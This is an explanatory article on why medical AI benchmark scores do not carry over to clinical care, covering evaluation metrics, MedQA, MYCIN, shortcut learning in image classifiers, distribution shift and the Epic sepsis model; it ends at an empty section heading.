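# Medical AI failures on basic clinical inference, and why high test scores do not carry over to care

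## What medical AI is tested on, and what a beginner in medicine can do

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that takes patient data, such as an X-ray, a blood result or a written history, and returns a finding, a risk estimate or advice. Researchers have built such programs since the 1970s. They usually test the programs on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with agreed answers, and the leading programs now score above doctors on some of the best-known benchmarks. Programs that score this high still sometimes miss a finding or draw a wrong conclusion where a medical student would not. Explaining such a failure requires knowing what kind of program it was, what its score measured, and what evidence there is that a student would have done better.

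### Four kinds of system

An image classifier takes a picture, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of a mole, and outputs a number for each condition on a fixed list, for example 0.83 for pneumonia. It produces no sentences and has no way to request a second picture. Developers score it by comparing its numbers with labels that doctors attached to the same pictures.

A risk model uses the patient's record (age, pulse, laboratory values, drugs) to compute the probability of an event such as death or sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). The answer key usually comes from the patient's later record, which shows whether the event occurred.

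Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar services, learn from large amounts of text and answer in text, which makes them harder to mark. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) put together 30 medical benchmarks for such models in *Medmarks* and found that even multiple-choice marking went wrong at first. Models chose the right option but lost the point because they did not follow the formatting instructions; GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt called for a concise answer. The team's marking function therefore accepts the letter, the exact text of the option, or both. For open answers, the team uses other language models as judges, two on almost every set, to compare the answer with a reference. Some newer judges had enough medical knowledge to correct a poor reference answer, which Warner and colleagues consider both a benefit and a problem.

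A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. A doctor can show it a scan and ask any question, so its answers aren't limited to a fixed list of conditions. Developers mostly score it on questions about images, using the same marking methods.

### Reading the scores

Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have pneumonia, and flags every patient it scores above a chosen threshold. The counts below are invented.

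| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients that the classifier flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients that it clears, here 810 of 900, also 90%. Although both figures are high, only half of the 180 flagged patients have pneumonia. This share, called the positive predictive value, falls as the disease gets rarer. If 10 patients in 1,000 had pneumonia instead of 100, the same classifier would flag 9 of them along with 99 healthy people, and about one flag in twelve would be correct.

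Lowering the threshold flags more of the sick patients but also more of the healthy ones, so sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold chosen. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a single threshold. It is the fraction of all possible pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, 90,000 pairs in this example, in which the sick patient has the higher number, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is what chance would give, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

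AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients by risk. Halving every risk the model outputs leaves its AUROC unchanged, even though a patient whose risk is 40% is now given a risk of 20%. The model has lost calibration, which is agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of being right. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, measured calibration in "decision models", programs that pick one of several supplied options and attach a probability to each. Among answers given a probability of 90% or more, one model, JEV, had an average stated confidence of 98.2% and got 98.3% right. Another, Solar Decide, had nearly the same average confidence, 97.9%, but got only 89.2% right.

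Calibration also does not follow overall accuracy. The weakest model in that study, Kev 4B, answered barely two thirds of all questions correctly, but it was wrong on just 3% of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence. Only 199 of its 1,273 answers reached that level of confidence.

### MedQA and questions about images

Those questions came from MedQA, probably the most familiar benchmark in the field. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) lists it in three of four medical leaderboards and in the evaluations of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Med-PaLM 2. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, built it from real and mock licensing exams for the United States, mainland China and Taiwan that anyone could find online. The English part has 12,723 questions, 1,273 of them in the test set. The team randomly removed one wrong option from each English question, leaving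 four, so blind guessing would score 25% on average.

Many test questions are vignettes, which are short written patient cases. In one, a 27-year-old man has had pain when urinating for three days. He recently had unprotected sex on a trip, he has diabetes and uses an insulin pump, and his mother has rheumatoid arthritis. His urine contains white blood cells, but a culture grows nothing. The options are chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis and the bacterium that causes syphilis. The correct answer is chlamydia, and the mother's arthritis is presumably included to make lupus seem plausible.

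The best program that Jin and colleagues tried in 2020 scored 36.7%. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, September 2026) tested fourteen models, and the best scored 94.7%. In October, the top configuration that Freyer and colleagues ran, GPT-6.1 Sol at its low reasoning setting, scored 96.9%. Nananukul and Kejriwal compared their results with an expert score of 87% and a pass mark of 60%. They took both figures from earlier work and did not test any doctors or students themselves. Their best score beat the expert figure on this exam but not on MedMCQA, a benchmark drawn from Indian medical entrance examinations, where it was 83.8% against 90% for experts.

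Scores also depend a good deal on the question format. Freyer and colleagues point out that each question offers only four possibilities and is written on the assumption that the information given is enough to choose one, whereas a real record may not contain enough to decide. Gains on MedQA also do not always carry over to other tests. According to *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), several small models tuned for medicine did well on exam sets of this type but scored below their own untuned versions on MR-Bench, a benchmark that includes choosing procedures and filling in medications.

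Vision-language models are tested on sets of questions about images. Each item has an image, such as a chest X-ray or microscope slide, a question like "Is there fluid around the left lung?", and an agreed answer. The score is the share of correct answers. It measures image reading only if the questions cannot be answered without the images.

MedQA has a small version of that problem. Freyer and colleagues flagged 108 of the 1,273 test questions because their wording suggested a figure that the text-only set does not contain. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.86% with those questions and 96.91% without them, which means it got 104 of the 108 right. Nobody checked how many of the 108 needed the figure, so the text may well have been enough. But the model was told to answer with only a single letter, and a refusal counted as an error, so a model that pointed out a missing figure, as a student could, would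 have been marked wrong.

### What beginners should manage

A novice-level task is a clinical task that medical students or first-year doctors have been shown, or are at least expected, to perform reliably. Medical AI has repeatedly failed at five such tasks: noticing that an image is missing, telling left from right, recognising an emergency, ignoring an irrelevant detail, and asking for missing information.

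The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), in *Core Entrustable Professional Activities for Entering Residency* (2017), describes 13 activities for graduates about to start residency, the hospital training that follows medical school in the United States. Vanderbilt School of Medicine, in *Core Entrustable Professional Activities*, explains that new residents should perform all of them without direct supervision on their first day, whatever their specialty. The AAMC expects graduates to handle irrelevant detail by filtering and ranking information from several sources and telling common, insignificant abnormalities from important ones. It expects them to handle missing information by seeking new findings and revising the list of possible diagnoses as those findings arrive. Graduates should use sensitivity, specificity and the frequency of the disease when reading a test result,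 and should look for help when a test goes beyond what they know.

Emergencies have their own entry, which lists warning signs such as chest pain, low blood pressure and a change in mental status. A student who misses a patient's decline, or notices it but does not call for help, needs immediate correction. The Canadian equivalent, *EPA 8* from the Association of Faculties of Medicine of Canada (AFMC), also treats failure to ask for help as a sign that a student is not ready.

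These documents record what a panel of medical educators expects. They contain no pass rates, and real first-year doctors surely fall short of them some of the time. So it matters what stands behind any claim that "a novice would manage this", and the support comes in three grades:

- A measured human baseline: people of a stated level of training worked on the same test items, and somebody counted their correct answers.
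- Clinicians' judgement: doctors who teach or supervise beginners say that a beginner should manage the task, as the AAMC's panel did, but nobody tested it on the items in question.
- Mere assertion: the writer finds it obvious.

Clinicians judge that a beginner can recognise an emergency, filter out irrelevant detail and ask for more information. The claim that any student would notice a missing X-ray is plausible, but it remains an assertion until someone gives students the same test items. The same is true of the claim that any student can tell left from right on a chest X-ray, which is slightly harder than it seems because the image conventionally shows the patient's right side on the viewer's left.

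The 60% pass mark on MedQA is the minimum an examinee must score, and the 87% is the experts' score. Neither baseline is an average student's score on those 1,273 questions.

### MYCIN and the cholera patient

The gap between a good score and ordinary clinical sense is much older than language models. MYCIN, a 1970s program, advised physicians on antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. The physician answered its questions about symptoms, test results and suspected bacteria, and the program then applied rules that its builders had written with help from specialists.

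*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN's prescriptions for ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital with those of five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a senior medical student. All worked from the same written summaries. Eight outside specialists, who didn't know that one of the prescribers was a computer, rated every prescription and the treatment the patients had actually received. They found MYCIN's choice acceptable in 65% of their ratings, compared with an average of 55.5% for the faculty, 45% for the resident and 30% for the student. The student's drugs would have missed a treatable organism in three of the ten cases, and MYCIN's in none.

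This human baseline was measured and carefully blinded, but it rests on ten cases and one novice student. The student did clearly worse on this task than a program that used no machine learning.

Five years later, in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), the computer scientist John McCarthy described how MYCIN would handle a case outside its task. He wrote that if MYCIN were told a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic, "and nothing else". The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before then, because cholera kills through fluid loss and the first step in treatment is to replace the fluid.

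McCarthy attributed the advice to limits in what the program could represent. MYCIN had entries for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but none for illness or death, and it did not represent the patient as something whose condition could change. In the part of the lecture titled *Common Sense Knowledge*, he added that MYCIN did not predict what a treatment would do. He also knew of no formalism that could conveniently express two processes running at once, in this case the antibiotic working while the fluid drains away.

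None of this could have shown up in the evaluation by Yu and colleagues, because every case was meningitis and the prescribers had only to choose antimicrobial drugs from a finished summary. The score therefore did not depend on whether a program knew that a patient can die of dehydration during a correct course of antibiotics. McCarthy only asserts that the physician "will presumably know" to treat the diarrhoea. This is very likely true, but nobody measured it, so no test result shows that the student who scored 30% would have saved the cholera patient.

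A fair defense of MYCIN is that it was never meant to handle cholera, and McCarthy partly accepted this. In the discussion printed with the lecture's closing part, *Common Sense Reasoning*, he said that the physician was there to supply the common sense, and that whether the program needed any of its own was "not clear in the MYCIN case". He was more troubled that MYCIN gave its advice on cholera with no warning that the disease was outside its field.

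MYCIN was easier to check than its successors in one respect, because people had written its rules. McCarthy could look through its entries and see that there was none for death. Today's image classifiers and risk models learn their rules from examples, and those rules can include shortcuts, which are cues that predict the answer in the training and test data but have no reliable link to the disease.

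## Models that learn cues which accompany disease instead of the disease

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. On the next X-ray the tube is much easier to see than the faint edge of the lung, so an image classifier that learns from such X-rays can score well by finding tubes. This can happen without a programming error because of the way developers usually train and test these models.

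### How training rewards a shortcut

Training uses pairs of an image x and a label y, which is 1 if the disease is on record and 0 if not. The model f turns each image into a number f(x), and a penalty ℓ measures how far that number is from the label. Training adjusts the model to make the average penalty over all n pairs as small as possible:

L(f) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

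This formula uses only the model's outputs and the labels, not the reason a pattern of pixels goes with a label. Two models that output the same numbers on the training images therefore have the same L, even if one responds to the lung and the other to the tube.

A model can make fewer errors by looking for the chest drain than by looking for the collapsed lung itself. Suppose 100 of 1,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung, and 80 of those 100 patients have a drain. Another 20 patients have a drain but no collapsed lung. A model that calls every drain a collapsed lung misses 20 cases and raises 20 false alarms, for a total of 40 errors. A model that relies on the edge of the lung might miss 30 cases and raise 27 false alarms, for a total of 57. Real training combines cues instead of choosing between two finished rules, but it relies on each cue to the extent that the cue lowers the training loss,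 L.

Developers test a model on images it hasn't seen to check whether it has memorised its training images. They usually get the test images by splitting one collection at random, so drains are about as common in them as in the training images. The model that detects drains therefore has an error rate of about 4% again. Testing on a random split can't reveal that a model relies on a cue present in both sets.

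In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but did no better than chance when position no longer matched shape. People would sort the images by shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked, because the moons were smaller, and the training data gave no indication of which rule the network's designers intended. Geirhos and colleagues add that larger datasets don't solve the problem, since they usually contain shortcuts too.

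Animals and people also rely on shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe laboratory rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze until the researchers found that they were smelling the paint. Students who memorize a chapter without understanding it can also do well on a multiple-choice exam.

### Pneumonia and the hospital's signature

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) believed their paper, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, was the first study of whether such models work at other hospitals. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. They attributed the difference to Mount Sinai's sicker patients and looser labelling, which counted a scan as positive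 if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

They trained one model on each of the two larger collections and one on both, then tested all three on X-rays from patients outside the training data. The table gives the AUROC for pneumonia.

| Training data | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both pooled | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
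| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model's AUROC was 0.931 on the two hospitals combined but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the hospitals separately, about the same as the models trained at one site. The combined score is higher because it includes comparisons between hospitals. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia cases and the NIH about 80% of the scans without pneumonia, so most of the pairs behind the AUROC compared a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia to an NIH patient without it. Zech and colleagues found that ranking every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan, using no other information, gave an AUROC of 0.861.

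A model can only do this if it can tell the hospitals apart. The team trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH scans and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai scans. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in a corner of the picture to mark the patient's side, but the network could identify the hospital without the token. The team divided each scan into 49 regions, and in a sample of NIH scans, an average of 36 regions per scan were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

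The most convincing evidence comes from an experiment in which the team varied how strongly pneumonia was associated with the hospital. They built sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the model's AUROC was 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on the pooled test but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

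Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its scores have wide margins (0.552 to 0.730 for the score of 0.641), and the fall there could be partly chance. The gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is too large for chance to explain. The model trained on both natural collections had the highest score of the three in Indiana. Pooling hospitals doesn't seem to have made that model worse, but it made the home test a poor guide to how good the model was.

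A model trained at a single hospital can also learn such cues. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were archived with inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

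### Collapsed lungs and marked moles

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) documents the chest drain problem in an existing model for the NIH collection. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and found that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set as having a drain or not, and 80% had one. The model's AUROC for collapsed lung was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Its positive predictive value was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without.

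The model did worst on patients with an untreated collapsed lung, who most needed it to work because the condition can kill them. A collapsed lung with a drain is already being treated and usually does little further harm.

A single sensitivity figure can hide a model's reliance on chest drains. Suppose a model detects 95% of collapsed lungs in patients with a drain and 50% in patients without one. If 80 of 100 test cases have drains, it detects 76 of those and 10 of the other 20, for a sensitivity of 86%. If 95 had drains, the sensitivity would rise to about 93% with no change to the model. It would still detect only half of the collapsed lungs in patients who have just arrived at an emergency department, because they have no drain yet.

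Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem hidden stratification, where one label covers groups that look different and carry different risks, and nobody has recorded which group each patient belongs to. It can happen even when a model hasn't learned a shortcut. A hip fracture model with an AUROC of 0.994 found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, presumably because subtle fractures are hard to see and rare in the data. There were only 38 subtle fractures, so the model missed about four.

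A medical student would be unlikely to mistake a drain for a collapsed lung, but a small collapsed lung without a drain can be hard for a beginner to spot. None of these studies gave students the same X-rays, so it is unknown whether students would find more of the untreated cases than the model did.

Ink caused a similar problem in dermatology. Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole with violet dye before they remove it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) examined how such marks affected a network already approved as a medical device in Europe, using three sets of images with 130 moles or melanomas in each. According to the medical news site Healio (2019), the ink raised the network's melanoma scores, so it flagged more harmless moles and its specificity fell significantly. A likely reason is that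 ink was more common around melanomas in the training images. This shortcut causes false alarms, which can lead to worry and perhaps an operation, whereas missing a collapsed lung can be fatal.

### COVID-19 from two different collections

In 2020 many teams needed X-rays of COVID-19 patients quickly and often took them from a different source than their X-rays of other patients. Every difference between the sources then predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this setup in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their 408 positive images came from an online repository that had collected them from scientific publications and websites, and their negative images came from the NIH collection of 112,120 scans. The models did well on held-out images from the same sources, but their predictive performance fell by half on X-rays from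 the Valencia region of Spain.

DeGrave and colleagues also tried to remove such cues by taking positive and negative cases from the same region, Valencia, but performance still dropped sharply on outside images. The negative cases came from one hospital, while the positive cases came from several hospitals and a different period. The models could apparently still use these differences to tell the two groups apart.

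A model's performance can drop at a new hospital for reasons other than shortcuts, and the team checked two of them. Simpler models might have been less prone to pick up stray cues, but their performance dropped just as much. The label "COVID-19" might also have meant different things in the two collections, since images in publications probably show clearer signs than those of people who merely tested positive. But the gap remained when the team counted only patients whose scans a radiologist had judged to show signs of the disease, so shortcuts are still the best explanation.

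DeGrave and colleagues also warn against relying on external validation, which means testing a finished model on patients from a place or time that supplied no training data, because some shortcuts still work on the new patients. Their models used the patient's position in the image, which differed between positive and negative cases in the second collection as well. A model can therefore appear sound at two hospitals even though it gets its answers from position.

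### Beer, beans and the patient's age

A knee X-ray shouldn't show what a person drinks. Hill and colleagues (2024), a team led from the New Hampshire hospital system Dartmouth Health, trained networks on knee X-rays to predict whether people abstained from beer or from refried beans. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reported that they had over 25,000 images. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reported an AUROC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

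Hill and colleagues don't attribute the results to chance, and they don't believe that beer or beans leave detectable signs in the knee. One plausible explanation is that a knee X-ray carries information about the patient's sex, build and hospital, which correlate with diet. The scores are modest, but a similar score for a medically plausible question, such as future knee pain, would probably have been accepted as a discovery.

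Models pick up personal characteristics from images. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston to predict four labels, including "no finding". They then froze the part of each model that converts an image into features and trained a new final layer to predict age, sex or race from those features. The new layers predicted these characteristics well, although the original models had not been trained to predict any of them.

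Yang and colleagues point out that a model can encode this information without using it, so they compared how strongly each model encoded it with how unequal the model's mistakes were across groups. The rate of missed disease differed by as much as 30 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Models that encoded age more strongly tended to have larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.82 for "no finding". This is strong evidence that the models use age, but not proof, because some other property of the models could drive both.

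A more direct test is to change the training data. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* does this with age and fluid around the lungs. In the original NIH data, patients with fluid were on average about three years older than those without. The researchers dropped selected patients until the difference was 11.2 years, and models trained on this biased set encoded age more strongly. Because they had strengthened the correlation themselves, the researchers knew which model should show a shortcut and could check whether their method found it.

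### What heat maps leave out

Developers often defend a classifier with a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that contributed most to the output. If the map highlights the lungs, the model seems to be using the right part of the image. Sometimes a map exposes a shortcut. The maps that DeGrave and colleagues made frequently highlighted the letters marking the patient's left or right side, arrows, and the edges of the picture.

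The team then tested whether the regions highlighted on the map affected the model's predictions. They swapped the side markers between a COVID-19 image and a negative one, and the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

Many shortcuts are hard to detect with a heat map, because it shows which part of an image a model used but not which feature it used there. A model that detects chest drains instead of collapsed lungs can produce a map that highlights the area where a doctor would look for a collapsed lung, because the drain lies over the chest. *Mask of Truth*, which covered parts of medical images and measured how the scores changed, had this problem with glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve. Covering regions of chest X-rays gave strong evidence of shortcuts. Covering regions of retinal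 photographs gave none, and the explanation method couldn't show whether the model used shortcuts, because a model can attend to the right region and still use the wrong feature there.

Other cues, such as image compression, scanner settings and the patient's age, have no specific location because they affect the whole picture. In the hospital experiment by Zech and colleagues, so many regions helped identify the hospital that the team had to subtract the average before the metal token stood out. Their maps were also coarse, with each cell covering 32 by 32 pixels of a 224 by 224 pixel image.

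A heat map looks just as persuasive when the task is absurd. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, a commentary on the language people use about AI, calls the heat maps for Hill and colleagues' knee networks spurious. A reader who saw only such a map could not tell that the knee contained no information about the answer.

### What removing a cue achieves

Developers can reduce a model's reliance on a known cue in several ways. They can crop or cover ink at the edge of a photograph or a letter in a corner, but this does little about the features that identify a hospital, which appear in most regions of the image. Balancing the training data helps more. In the experiment by Zech and colleagues, giving both hospitals the same rate of pneumonia lowered the home score from 0.899 to 0.739, almost equal to the Indiana score. The lower home score was a more accurate estimate of the model's performance.

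Developers can also change what training minimises. GroupDRO, a widely used method, divides patients into groups and minimises the largest group error instead of the average error over all patients. In the invented drain example, the model misses 5% of one group and 50% of the other. The average is 14% because the first group is four times as large, but GroupDRO works to reduce the 50%. Another approach penalises the model if the patient's group can be predicted from its internal representation of the image.

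Yang and colleagues tested both kinds of method. The ordinary models' miss rates for enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults, and the corrected models closed that gap with a similar AUROC. But the corrected models were not reliably fair at other hospitals. In five of 16 combinations of condition and patient characteristic, models that were fairer where they were trained tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more, fairness in the two settings had only a weak positive correlation. Models that encoded less about the patient's group were the fairest at new sites.

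An earlier version of that study, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), tests one model at Stanford and then in Boston. At Stanford, the model wrongly labeled sick men and women as healthy at nearly the same rate. In Boston, that error rate was 0.8 percentage points higher for men and 3.9 points higher for women.

All of this assumes that someone knows the cue and has recorded which patients have it. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) makes this point about GroupDRO and similar methods, and proposes a way to identify the groups when the records are incomplete. The usual check, comparing scores across recorded attributes such as age or sex, would have missed the drains because nobody had recorded them.

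Software can search for unrecorded groups by clustering images that the model represents similarly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version of this on X-rays of collapsed lungs. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in the cluster where the model made few errors and 17% in the cluster where it made many, so a doctor comparing the clusters would probably have noticed the difference. The same method barely separated the groups in X-rays of hands, arms and shoulders.

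*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that such failures happen because training leads networks to discard variation that doesn't matter for the label, so a network's description of an image may no longer contain the difference that someone is searching for. The paper instead looks for failing groups in the images' frequency content. The argument about discarded variation can't hold for every cue, since the hospital explained more of the variation in Zech and colleagues' images than pneumonia did. But the description may well omit a property of the image that makes the model fail without being a cue the model uses.

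Another recent tool, *RoentMod*, makes synthetic changes to chest X-rays to find a model's shortcuts and correct them. *SHORTKIT-ML* combines several tests of a model's internal representations. It describes the problem as urgent because developers now build many medical programs on the same large pre-trained models, so one shortcut can spread to all of them.

### When a companion of disease is good evidence

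Doctors often use indirect evidence. An enlarged heart is more common in old people, and a portable X-ray often means the patient was too ill to go to the radiology department. A doctor who ignored such facts would make worse diagnoses, so it seems odd to stop a model from using them.

This objection is partly right, and removing cues does have a drawback. When Yang and colleagues made error rates more equal between groups for "no finding", calibration became less equal. Theoretical work had already shown that if a disease is more common in one group, a model generally can't give correct probabilities for both groups and also make errors at the same rates in both.

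The effect of a learned cue depends largely on whether the person reading the output already knows the cue. A radiologist who knows that a patient is 85 takes age into account, so if the model has also done so without showing it, age is counted twice. A risk model that lists age among its inputs avoids this problem because the doctor can see that the estimate already includes age.

The link between cue and disease must also hold for patients who still need a diagnosis. Drains accompany collapsed lungs in most hospitals, so a model that detects drains might do well at many of them. Zech and colleagues note that such a model can generalise well and still have little clinical use. In the emergency department, it could call a collapsed lung normal because the patient doesn't have a drain yet.

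*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, a program that learned from hospital records a rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often in those records, because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. The rule correctly predicted deaths under that care, but a hospital that used it to choose which patients to send home would have denied patients with asthma the treatment that lowered their risk.

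## What happens when patients, equipment or practice differ from the training data

The asthma rule would have stopped being true as soon as a hospital acted on it and sent patients with asthma home. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it receives in use.

### Inputs, frequency and the right answer

Let X be everything a model receives about a patient, such as the pixels of an X-ray or a list of blood results, and let Y be the correct answer, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. P(X) describes how often each kind of input occurs, P(Y) how often each answer is correct, and P(Y|X) how likely an answer is for a patient with a given input. Any of the three can change:

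- P(X) changes when the inputs look different, for example because a clinic has bought a new camera or treats older patients.
- P(Y) changes when the disease is more or less common, for example when a program moves from a specialist clinic to a general practice.
- P(Y|X) changes when the same findings call for a different answer. A new guideline can change the recommended drug overnight for a patient whose record is the same as the day before.

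Training gives a model an estimate of P(Y|X), the probability of an outcome Y given inputs X, and the accuracy of that estimate depends on the training examples. New inputs reduce accuracy only a little if the training data included plenty of similar patients, but can reduce it a lot if there were hardly any.

A shortcut doesn't hurt a model's accuracy until the correlation behind it stops holding. For example, a model that detects chest drains instead of the disease they treat can miss the disease in patients who don't have a drain yet. A change in the data can also hurt a model that uses no shortcut, as when a blurred photograph hides signs of disease.

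### The same test where the disease is rarer

Changes in frequency are the easiest to calculate. If p is the share of patients who have the disease, then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

If a model has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and 30% of patients in a specialist clinic have the disease, the formula puts the share of correct flags at 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or 79%. In a general practice where 2% of patients have it, the share is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098), or about 16%.

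The model is equally informative in both places, since a flag multiplies the odds of disease by nine (0.9 divided by 0.1) in each. The odds rise from 3:7 to 27:7 in the clinic and from 2:98 to 18:98 in the practice, where patients start from much lower odds.

Developers can correct a model's probabilities for a change in disease frequency if they know the new frequency. Suppose a model built at a specialist clinic, where 30% of patients have the disease, gives a patient a 50% chance of having it, which is odds of 1:1. At a general practice where 2% of patients have the disease, a patient with the same findings has lower odds. The overall odds of disease are 3:7 at the clinic and 2:98 at the practice, which is 21 times lower, so the patient's odds become 1:21, a probability of under 5%. This correction works only if the disease looks the same in both places. Often it doesn't, because specialists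 see more advanced cases than general practitioners do, and early disease is harder to detect. The model's sensitivity then falls too, and adjusting for frequency won't restore it.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the software that many American hospitals use to keep patient records. In 2018 it released a model that computes a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 throughout a patient's stay and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

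Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, which had supplied none of the training data. The AUROC was 0.63. Epic's documentation had given a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalizations, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's summary of the study.

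According to the newsletter Patient Safety Solutions, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. With sepsis in 6.6% of hospitalizations, the frequency formula gives a positive predictive value of 12%, which matches the study's finding and means that about seven in eight alerts were false.

The drop from Epic's figures may reflect different definitions of sepsis as well as different patients, and nobody has separated the two effects. The Michigan team used criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and from Medicare, while Epic relied on billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that billing codes alone were an imprecise definition and not the clinically meaningful one.

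*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), a later study at the same hospital, found a more serious problem. The researchers tested whether the model's predictions came early enough to tell doctors anything new. They treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate measurement (a blood test that rises in severe sepsis) as the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis. They scored the model on 77,582 hospitalizations with three cut-off times.

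| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the doctor's first such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model's predictions were no better than chance before doctors had acted. Kamran and colleagues suspect that this is partly because its inputs include antibiotics. Patients on antibiotics are more likely to have sepsis, so this input improves the model's score in any test on past records. But those patients are on antibiotics because a doctor has already thought of an infection, so this cue, like the chest drain, appears only once treatment has started. This problem is usually called label leakage.

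Part of the drop seems to come from having less data early in a stay. Records held a median of 22 orders at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when patients met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but none of the doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. Both the missing data and the reliance on doctors' orders therefore seem to have contributed.

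The doctors ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria in 84.8% of the sepsis cases. This is only a partial baseline for comparison with the model, because the study doesn't include how often the doctors placed the same orders for patients who never developed sepsis. Epic replied that other organizations had used the model in different workflows and published on its benefits to patients. Becker's Hospital Review quoted the reply in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*.

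### The revised model at four health systems

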